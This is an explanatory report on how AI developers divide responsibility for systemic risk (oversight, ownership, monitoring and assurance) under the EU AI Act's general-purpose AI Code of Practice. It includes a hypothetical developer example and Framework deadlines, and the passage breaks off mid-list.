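# How AI developers have assigned responsibility for systemic risk under the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice

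## What the EU rules require and which developers they bind

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. Chapter V covers the large models on which many of these systems run, and places the heaviest duties on the companies that make the most capable models. They must assess and reduce the risk that these models cause large-scale harm.

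The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes in more detail how a company can do this. Signing it is voluntary, but under Commitment 8 a company that signs undertakes to define who on its board, among its executives and in its working teams is responsible for systemic risks.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The standard example is the language model behind a chatbot. The definition contains no numerical threshold, so in its guidelines the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is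 one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

The duties fall on the provider, which Article 3(3) defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. (The wording is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act after the changes of July 2026.) Providers based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer a model there, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. A company that only adapts someone else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code.

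Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Code's examples, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyber-attacks, and humans losing the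 ability to direct or shut down a model.

Because capability is hard to measure, a model is presumed under Article 51 of the Act to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). By that estimate, a model with 120 billion parameters exceeds the threshold after training on about 14 trillion tokens.

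The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the presumption, or of learning that it will meet it, which can be well before training ends. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

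The number of companies bound by these obligations depends on a training-compute threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations, that is already dated. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5-15 providers would be subject to the obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, most of them far from the frontier, and urged the European Commission to raise it or find a better test. The Commission lists the threshold as under review. A developer just above it today may therefore fall outside the rules later, though developers at the frontier will remain bound wherever it is set.

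### What Article 55 requires

Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out on a page of its own, adds four duties for providers of these models:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
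- to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

All four duties fall on the provider as a whole. Article 55 does not require a board to approve the risk assessment, an executive to take responsibility for it, or anyone other than the model's builders to check the work. A company could satisfy the article's wording by having its chief scientist do everything, provided the evaluations and safeguards were good enough. This omission was a choice, since the same Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff (Article 17(1)(m)).

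Under Article 54, the authorised representative of a non-EU provider must verify that the provider has fulfilled its Article 55 obligations, and must end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. But the representative works under a mandate from the provider, and its role does not determine who inside the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

### What the Code adds, and what signing it does

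The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this last chapter elaborates on the four duties in Article 55 and goes far beyond current industry practice.

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter obliges signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk across all levels of the organisation, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. It is linked to the legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk because the chapter's glossary defines "systemic risk mitigations" to include governance mitigations, such as Commitment 8, as well as technical ones.

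A provider has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that does not rely on a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signatories have a known route to compliance because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take commitments under a code into account.

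The route has limits, and the legislators spelled them out in July 2026. In recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Compliance with a harmonised standard does: a company that follows one benefits from a legal presumption that it complies with the obligations the standard covers. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. (The phrase "approved code of practice" survives in Article 55(2), apparently as a leftover.)

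Measure 8.1, under Commitment 8, contains its own presumption. A signatory that adopts the four arrangements it describes, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to fulfil that Measure. This is not a presumption that the signatory complies with Article 55, so the Commission can still find that a company with all four arrangements has assessed its risks badly. Conversely, breaking a commitment does not seem to be enough for a fine under Article 101. Those fines are for infringing the Act, so if a signatory never set up the committee it promised, the Commission would still have to connect that failure to a duty in the Act itself.

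### The management body

Commitment 8 uses the term "management body", which comes from European company law and financial regulation. The glossary defines it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, with two functions. The executive function is to set the organisation's strategy, objectives and overall direction and run the business day to day, and the supervisory function is to oversee and monitor executive decision-making. National law determines whether the two functions are performed by different people within one body or by distinct parts of it.

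Microsoft, for example, has a single board of directors, on which the chief executive sits with outside directors. The outside directors do most of the supervising, largely through committees, while the chief executive and senior managers run the company. SAP, the German software company, has two boards. Its Executive Board manages the business, its Supervisory Board appoints and monitors the Executive Board, and nobody may be a full member of both. (SAP has not signed the Code and is included only to show the structure.) SAP's membership lists therefore show who manages and who supervises, whereas at Microsoft one has to look at what each person does.

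The definition fits American companies awkwardly because a head of research or a vice president for safety often has no seat on the board, and so may not belong to any "corporate organ" in the strict sense. Yet the Code gives such job titles as examples of members of the management body in its executive function. The sensible reading is that the executive function includes the senior executives who run the company, whether or not they are directors. On a stricter reading, few American developers could use the arrangements in Measure 8.1.

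Commitment 8 assigns duties to roles and bodies but creates no personal liability. A company may assign oversight to a committee or monitoring to a chief risk officer, but the company, as provider, still owes the duties in Article 55, and the Commission can fine it under Article 101. Taking on such a role does not make an executive a provider. Directors and officers may owe their company separate duties under national company law, which the Code does not change.

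### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must use other adequate means to show that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations. The list does not mark which signatories have models with systemic risk. The authoritative source for that would be the list of such models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish.

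For some companies there is little doubt. The chairs of the safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models to which the obligations apply. xAI chose to sign the one chapter written for providers of this kind, which is strong evidence though not proof, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies without such models to sign it as well. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the whole Code and train large models of their own. They probably belong in the group too, but here the signature alone establishes nothing. That makes seven developers:

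| Signatory | Chapters signed | Grounds for counting it among providers with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | All three | The chairs of the safety chapter named a model of each |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | It signed the chapter meant for such providers |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | All three | They train large models; the signatory list does not settle the point |

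The other fifteen signatories range from IBM and Cohere to small European firms such as Pleias. For most of them, the relevant chapters are probably those on transparency and copyright.

The European Commission's list of signatories to the code has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. Accexible, the first company on an earlier copy of the list, is no longer on it. All the large developers that signed were still listed in September 2026, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, which Bertuzzi (2025) named as early signatories in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

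Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025 and still has not signed it. In the summer of 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta had accepted a separate European code on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not address systemic risk or Commitment 8.

### When the duties apply

The duties in Chapter V, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

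The extra time applies to individual models, which limits its value for Commitment 8, because a company assigns responsibility across its whole organisation. The three models that the chairs named in July 2025 were already on the EU market, so the later deadline applies to them. But a provider that has released even one new model with systemic risk since August 2025 already has Article 55 duties for that model. If it relies on the Code to show that it meets those duties, it needs its committee, risk owners and monitors in place now.

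## The four responsibilities a developer must assign

Measure 8.1 requires a company to define who manages systemic risk at every level of its organisation and to divide four responsibilities among those levels. It also recommends a more detailed arrangement for each responsibility. A company that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the obligation. A company that organises itself differently can still fulfil it, but has to explain how.

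### Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance

Risk oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. The overseers question the people who test models and choose safeguards, rather than doing this work themselves, and demand changes if the answers are poor.

Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves. If tests show that a model would help an amateur produce a pathogen, the risk owner must make sure the company fixes the problem or holds the model back. The owner also manages the response to serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief needs to run the model).

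Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking their work. A monitor may work out how an attacker could misuse a model, assess how likely that is, and check whether the safeguards the owners promised are in place.

Risk assurance gives the board or another independent body an opinion on whether the company's processes are adequate. Unlike a monitor, who follows the work from within management as it happens, an assurance provider examines the work and its monitoring from outside management. This means the board does not have to rely on the executives' own account.

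Ownership and monitoring overlap in the Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. Owners manage the processes for assessing risk, but the arrangement for monitors includes "conducting risk assessments". These roles are compatible if the monitor's team carries out the assessment and the owner has to act on it. If a developer's research division runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, someone outside that division should at least be responsible for the result.

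The four responsibilities are a minimum, because Measure 8.1 introduces them with "includes". Under the chapter's glossary, that word means a company may add to the list but not remove anything from it.

The four responsibilities do not expressly include deciding whether to release a model. That decision falls under Measure 4.2, which requires signatories to go ahead only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table comparing developers' safety policies, lists Measures 4.2 and 8.1 together under decision-making. The two measures also belong together in practice, because a company can assign all four responsibilities without making clear who makes the final decision on a release.

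### The five levels

A signatory must spread the responsibilities over five levels of its organisation:

1. the supervisory side of the management body, usually the board, or a council or similar body that is independent;
2. the executive side of the management body, meaning the senior executives;
3. the relevant operational teams;
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, if available;
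5. external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if available.

The words "if available" mean that a signatory does not breach the Measure merely by lacking an internal audit department. But a signatory without one would have trouble qualifying for the presumption, which requires an internal audit function "or equivalent".

A single responsibility can span more than one level. Ownership extends from executives to operational teams, and assurance may come from employees, outsiders or both. A developer that names a responsible vice president but nobody in the teams that train the models has left out a level.

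### The arrangements that earn the presumption

For each responsibility, Measure 8.1 describes who should hold it. Small and mid-sized companies have lighter versions of three of the four arrangements.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Lighter version for small and mid-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One supervisory board member may take the main responsibility |
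| Risk ownership | Suitable executives who also run research, product development or other core business that may give rise to the risk; they give parts of the task to operational managers | None |
| Risk support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run that core business | At least one executive with this task |
| Risk assurance | A relevant party, such as the head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent behind it and external assurance as appropriate | The board, in its supervisory function, periodically assesses the company's processes |

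For oversight, a company needs a "specific committee" or a suitable independent body. A board that discusses systemic risk only in full session probably does not qualify. A safety committee made up of the company's own executives probably does not either, since its members would be supervising themselves. The wording is unclear about arrangements between these two. The glossary defines "independent external" as describing outsiders who do not depend on the company financially or otherwise, but it does not define an independent body.

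Risk ownership goes to the people whose work creates the risk. A head of research decides what the company trains and when, and can change a training run far more easily than a safety team can repair its results. If the safety team were the sole owner, researchers could treat the risk as someone else's problem. A company therefore departs from this arrangement if it makes its vice president for safety the only risk owner. Owners may delegate parts of the task to managers of particular research areas or products, who may delegate parts of it in turn.

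These descriptions are short, and a company could satisfy them with a committee that seldom meets and an auditor who sees little. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written model wording that fills some of the gaps. In August 2025 METR published what was in effect a form to complete, with brackets where a company would insert job titles. By November, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contained several additions:

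- The oversight committee meets at least once a quarter, has expertise in risk, and takes serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive.
- The head of internal audit is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board.
- The auditors can interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits.
- Independent third parties examine the company at least quarterly, and staff can comment anonymously on their report.

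Measure 8.1 does not require any of these additions. METR took them from its own earlier recommendations, an academic paper, and rating criteria by SaferAI, another nonprofit. METR warns that the document may not comply fully with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations. The additions are still useful to someone judging an assignment, because each concerns whether a role works in practice.

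### The monitor may not run research or products

Only one of the four arrangements in Measure 8.1 includes an outright prohibition. The executive responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development.

Someone who both owns a risk and monitors how it is managed has a conflict of interest. A head of research, for example, has a launch date to meet, competitors to worry about and a team that wants to see its work released. If the same person also judges whether the tests for biological risk were thorough enough, they will tend to count doubtful results in favour of release, even if they act in good faith. Likewise, under METR's model wording, the monitor is responsible for seeing that the risk management processes run properly but should not be the risk owner.

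Under this prohibition, a chief financial officer or general counsel can be the monitor, but a chief executive cannot, because they run the whole company, including research and products.

The prohibition is harder to apply to a head of safety research. It covers only activities that may produce systemic risk, and studying how models fail mostly reduces that risk. But safety teams often also help train the models the company sells, for instance by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. The more a safety executive's job consists of building the product, the less they can claim to be monitoring it from outside.

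The rule also does not cover reporting lines. A company whose chief risk officer reports to the head of research may comply with the literal wording, provided the risk officer counts as a member of the management body in its executive function. But the head of research would then set the budget and pay of the person overseeing their work. The company would find it hard to show that this arrangement is appropriate for its risks, and it might also fall short of Measure 8.3, on risk culture, which lists sufficient independence for risk staff among its indicators.

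### Small and mid-sized companies

The lighter versions are for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs). Under EU definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For an SMC the limits are 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million.

Few developers of the most advanced models are this small, but some may qualify as SMEs. A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so a young laboratory with 200 staff, hardly any revenue and billions of euros from investors could in principle qualify, as long as it does not belong to a larger group.

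Such a company can earn the presumption much more easily. One director can take the main responsibility for oversight. The company does not need an internal audit function if its board periodically assesses its processes, for example by approving the review of its Framework. The monitoring rule requires only that at least one executive monitor the risks, and it does not repeat the ban on that executive running research or products. Read literally, it would let a small company's chief scientist monitor the risks of their own research.

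That concession is generous to a small company whose model may be as dangerous as a large competitor's, since a model's capabilities do not depend on how many people its developer employs. The chapter's recital on smaller companies says that simplified compliance should be possible "as proportionate", so the AI Office has some grounds to expect more from a small developer at the frontier.

### "Suitable" and "as appropriate"

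Under the Measure, a company divides the responsibilities across the five levels "as suitable" for its governance structure and organisational complexity. It qualifies for the presumption by adopting the four arrangements "as appropriate" for the systemic risks of its models.

The glossary doesn't define "suitable", so the word probably has its ordinary meaning. A large corporate group might reasonably leave oversight to a committee of the parent company's board, while a developer with a single office might need only one layer of managers between its executives and its researchers.

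The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable *and necessary* to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This is a fairly demanding standard, and it does not take convenience or cost into account. Two companies with identical organisation charts might need different arrangements. A company whose model is close to its own limit for biological risk might need a committee that meets every month, a large monitoring team and outside auditors. Two meetings a year and an internal review might be enough if the model barely exceeds the compute threshold. The chapter's recital on proportionality supports this reading, since it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risks.

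A company probably cannot drop one of the four arrangements as inappropriate and keep the presumption. The signatory must adhere to "all of the following", which suggests that the qualifier lets a company adjust how much it does under each heading but not skip one. External assurance is different because it has its own "as appropriate". A company with modest risks may be able to do without it, but a developer at the frontier would find that difficult to defend.

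### When a company misses the presumption

A signatory that departs from any one of the arrangements loses the presumption of compliance for the whole of Measure 8.1, but it may still comply. The Measure requires only that it define the four responsibilities clearly and spread them over the levels in a way that suits the company.

The company loses the benefit of the doubt and must justify its own arrangement. It has to show that each of the four responsibilities exists and that somebody holds it, and explain why the division suits its structure. Because signatories agree to interpret every Measure in light of its objective, the company also has to show that its arrangement serves the purpose of the standard one, which is to have someone without a stake in the launch examine the risks and tell the board about them.

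The chapter's recital on innovation may help, because it supports alternative means that are more efficient and achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". The company should record its reasons, since the AI Office can ask for them.

A company that earns the presumption could still be found non-compliant. The Code does not specify whether the AI Office may rebut the presumption, but the qualifier "as appropriate" leaves room for it to do so, because a committee that never meets would not be appropriate for any systemic risk. The presumption also covers only Measure 8.1, not the separate Measures on resources and risk culture.

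Even adhering to the whole Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the AI Act, according to the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

### The Commission's study of October 2026

The European Commission published a study of these questions, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared. The official catalogue names no individual author and lists the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

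The study examines how to interpret Commitment 8, and in particular what providers should prioritise. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because, according to the abstract, "the need for clarification is greatest here". It also compares the three Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with implementation priorities for each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The abstract does not include the priorities, the checklist items or a position on any disputed point.

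The study sets out the usual methods of interpretation in EU law. Literal interpretation is based on the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation on the surrounding text and related laws, and teleological interpretation on the purpose of the provision. The study also considers two general principles, proportionality (a rule should not demand more than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should be read in a way that gives it practical effect).

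These methods can lead to different answers, for example when a small company's chief scientist monitors the risks, a case the abstract does not discuss. A literal reading allows this because the rule for small companies does not include the ban. A systematic reading also supports it, since the lighter rules for oversight and assurance also replace the main rule. A teleological reading weighs against it, because monitoring only one's own work adds little. Proportionality would favour the company if it has three executives who all build the model. *Effet utile* would weigh against it if another executive is free to do the job.

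The study does not bind signatories, the Commission or courts, because it is not legislation, a formal decision or part of the Code. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but the catalogue describes the study as a report that answers a research question and does not call it guidance. A company would still be wise to go through the checklist, because the officials who assess its Framework belong to the department listed as the study's author. They may well ask about any differences between the company's assignment of responsibilities and the study's recommendations.

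### The three lines model

The division of labour in Measure 8.1 comes from the "three lines of defence", a risk management model that is standard in banking and common in other industries. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set out the model in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020 as the Three Lines Model.

In a bank, the first line is the lending department, which decides who gets a loan and is responsible for the risk that borrowers will not repay. The second line is a risk department, which sets limits, measures the bank's exposure and challenges the lenders' decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. In the Code's terms, the lending department has ownership, the risk department is responsible for support and monitoring, internal audit for assurance, and the board for oversight.

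Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could close gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective and help boards supervise executives. The Code's drafters seem to have known the paper. In a footnote to its example framework, METR puts the Code's phrase about a "cascading responsibility structure" next to an almost identical phrase of Schuett's.

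Some of the better evidence that the model works comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), in which Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks. The index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2009 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during it.

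This supports having a powerful, independent monitor. It supports the model as a whole less strongly, because the index did not measure whether a bank had three separate lines. Cautious banks may also be more likely to hire strong risk officers and to lend carefully, in which case the risk officers would explain only part of the result.

Most of the evidence against the three lines comes from the same crisis. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that many banks had adopted them with their regulators' encouragement, and that this had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

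In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto similarly criticised the incentives of risk-takers, the second line's lack of independence and expertise, and the subjective risk assessments of internal auditors. They proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. The Code partly resembles this proposal, with external assurance providers as its fifth level and the AI Office outside the company.

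Most of these criticisms are of banks that had the structure in name only, so they strengthen the case for keeping the monitor out of research and product development. But the banks that failed also had organisation charts, so a chart is little evidence that the structure works in practice.

An AI developer may also lose more expertise than a bank does by keeping its monitor independent. A bank's risk department can check a trader's positions against market prices and decades of data on losses. Nobody has comparable data on the chance that a model will help someone carry out a biological attack, and the people best able to judge that chance are often those who built the model. However, Measure 8.1 separates responsibilities without stopping anyone from talking, so a monitor can question the researchers every day, and hire former researchers, without running the research.

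### A worked example

Halden is a hypothetical developer that has 1,200 employees and is too large for the lighter rules. Its board consists of the chief executive and six outside directors. Its five executives are the chief executive, the chief scientist (who runs research), the chief product officer, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer.

Halden assigns the responsibilities as follows:

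| Responsibility | Assignment at Halden |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A risk committee of three outside directors |
| Risk ownership | The chief scientist, for risks from training and internal use; the chief product officer, for risks after release and for serious incidents. Each names managers for cyber-attack, biological and other risks |
| Risk support and monitoring | The chief risk officer, whose team conducts the risk assessments |
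| Risk assurance | The head of internal audit, who reports to the risk committee and hires an outside firm once a year |

This assignment should qualify for the presumption of compliance. A specific committee oversees the risk, and the risk owners run the work that creates it. The person who monitors the risk runs neither research nor products. The auditor has the support of both a department and outside experts, and all five levels have a role.

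Suppose Halden is testing a new model. Its rules require stronger safeguards before release if the model can solve at least 12 of 20 hacking exercises. In the first round, the model solves 11. The chief risk officer suspects the testers gave it too few attempts and orders a second round, in which it solves 13. The chief scientist, who owns the risk, must now add the safeguards, and the launch slips by a month. If the chief scientist refuses, the chief risk officer takes the matter to the risk committee. Some months later, the head of internal audit checks whether the tests followed the company's procedure and tells the committee what was wrong with the first round.

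In the second version, the chief risk officer resigns shortly before the tests, and the chief executive gives the monitoring to the chief scientist, who knows the models best. The committee, the product officer and the auditor stay in place, and every responsibility is still assigned to someone. The model scores 11 out of 20, but the person who must decide whether a second round is worth the delay also promised the launch date, and no second round takes place.

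Halden has lost the presumption because its monitor now runs research. To show that it still meets Measure 8.1, it would need to show what replaces the missing independence. It might have an outside evaluator conduct the assessments and report directly to the risk committee until a new chief risk officer arrives. That could be a decent argument for two months, but it would be a poor one after two years, particularly for a company that could afford to hire someone.

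Halden could also move the monitoring to the chief financial officer, the only remaining executive who runs neither research nor products. This would remove the conflict, but it could be appropriate for the risks only if the finance chief had the old risk team, access to the models and enough time. A monthly slide presentation from the chief scientist would not be enough.

### Questions to put to any assignment

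Outside assessors look for much the same things as the Code. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk. Together with the wording of Measure 8.1 and METR's additions, they suggest the following questions for anyone making or judging an assignment:

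1. Which committee or independent body oversees systemic risk, and do any of its members also run the company?
2. Which executives own the risks, and do they control the research and products that create them?
3. Which managers below them are responsible for particular risks, such as cyber-attacks?
4. Which executive monitors the owners, and does that person have any responsibility for research or products?
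5. Who conducts the risk assessments, and who can order another round of tests?
6. Who tells the board whether the processes are adequate, and can that person reach the board without going through the chief executive?
7. Who makes the final decision to release a model, and what happens if the monitor objects?
8. Who takes charge when a serious incident occurs?
9. If the company departs from one of the four arrangements, what does it do instead, and why should that work as well?

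## Where the assignment is recorded and what outsiders can read

A signatory records its division of responsibilities in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The AI Office receives the whole document, while the public may get a summary or nothing at all.

### What the Framework must contain

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility under Commitment 8. The company does not have to name individuals, attach an organisation chart or set out who reports to whom. One sentence assigning oversight to the board's risk committee, with similar sentences for ownership, monitoring and assurance, might be enough. But Measure 8.1 requires the company to define responsibilities clearly, so a Framework that leaves everything to "senior leadership" would fall short.

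The company must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. It must explain how it will update the Framework and how it determines that a new version is "confirmed". The glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines a confirmed document as one that has received the approvals required under the applicable governance procedures. The Code does not specify who must give those approvals, so a company may require a board vote or only one executive's signature. This matters when judging an assignment, because whoever approves the Framework can also change who is responsible.

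### A worked calendar

Measure 1.1 requires the company to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier.

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 1 September and plans to release its model on 20 October. Four weeks after notification is 29 September, and two weeks before release is 6 October. The provider must therefore confirm the Framework by 29 September. The other dates follow from Measures 1.3, 1.4 and 7.7, assuming that the provider uses all the time it has and that no public holidays intervene:

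| Date | What the provider must do by then |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Notify the Commission (the starting point of this example) |
| 29 September | Confirm the Framework, including the assignment of responsibilities |
| 6 October | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework, within five business days of confirming it |
| 20 October | Give the AI Office the Model Report and release the model |
| 10 November | Deliver the full Model Report, if the AI Office has accepted a delay of 15 business days |
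| 20 October of the next year | Reassess the Framework, unless something requires it sooner |

If the launch were postponed to December, the first deadline would still be 29 September. Bringing the launch forward to 6 October would move that deadline to 22 September. The deadlines based on notification and release fall on the same day when a company releases its model exactly six weeks after notification. If the gap is longer, the notification date determines the deadline.

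For large developers the gap will usually be longer, because the duty to notify can arise months before training ends. A company building its first model with systemic risk must decide who is responsible while the model is still in training. A company with a confirmed Framework from an earlier model has presumably met the deadline, provided the Framework is up to date.

Under Measure 7.2, the company must describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed with the particular model, and whether outside evaluators informed the decision. That should give the AI Office an account of release decisions, which the Framework may lack because Measure 8.1 does not expressly require one. If the AI Office lets a company deliver the full report late, the company must still provide this part in an interim report without delay.

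### Updates and changelogs

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to keep its Framework up to date. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

The Framework of Halden, the hypothetical developer whose chief risk officer resigned, assigns monitoring to the chief risk officer. Once the chief executive gives that task to the chief scientist, the document is wrong and Halden is no longer following it. Halden has to update the text, give its reason in the changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would then know that the person doing the monitoring also runs research. If Halden had hired a new chief risk officer instead, it would have had nothing to update, since the Framework refers to the post rather than its holder.

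A signatory must also reassess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The company examines whether its processes suit the risks of its models, looking 12 months ahead. It also lists each time it failed to follow the Framework, explains why, and plans remedies for failures that could recur.

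That list would be among the best evidence of whether an assignment works. But Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office automatic access only to the Framework and its updates. It does not mention the assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

Changelogs would help the public too, if companies published them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study by SaferAI, compared successive versions of two companies' documents. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that could be involved in approving its response to a dangerous capability. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". In August 2025 xAI turned several firm commitments, including one on external testing of its safeguards, into things it "may" do. SaferAI found no clear justification for either set of changes. Anthropic, by contrast, published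 extensive reasoning with its revision of February 2026. SaferAI also cautions that a company can rewrite a public document without changing what it does internally. A published changelog could clarify whether its practices had changed.

### Records of decisions

The Framework describes who should make decisions, and the records kept under Measure 10.1 should show who made them. The measure requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the Code. Halden's records should show who ordered the second round of hacking tests, who accepted the result and when the risk committee heard about it. A company that relies on an innovative process, including one that departs from the standard arrangements in Measure 8.1, must also keep its justification.

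Companies need not keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but an account assembled a year later from emails and meeting notes may make the decision look more orderly than it was. A company that wants its account to be believed should record what was decided, who decided it and any objections at the time.

The Code is unclear about how long to keep such records. It sets a minimum of ten years after release, but that sentence comes after a list of technical documents and before the paragraph on key decisions, so it may cover only the technical documents. A late-2025 comparison sheet from the Future of Life Institute applies the minimum to both. Keeping everything for ten years is safe and inexpensive.

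### What the public gets

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A signatory need not publish a Framework summary if all its models qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

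The Measure does not require the summary to cover responsibilities. The published version of a Model Report must describe the "safety and security mitigations", but the assignment of responsibility counts as a governance mitigation. A company could therefore describe its filters and encryption at length without saying who is in charge of them. The Code's purpose is a reason to include this information, since outside researchers can hardly help assess a company's risk management if they do not know how it works. However, the company makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

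Outsiders often have more than this minimum, partly because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. But the published document may not be the one the AI Office holds. Anthropic, for example, has published both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework.

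Even a generous public document usually leaves out four things:

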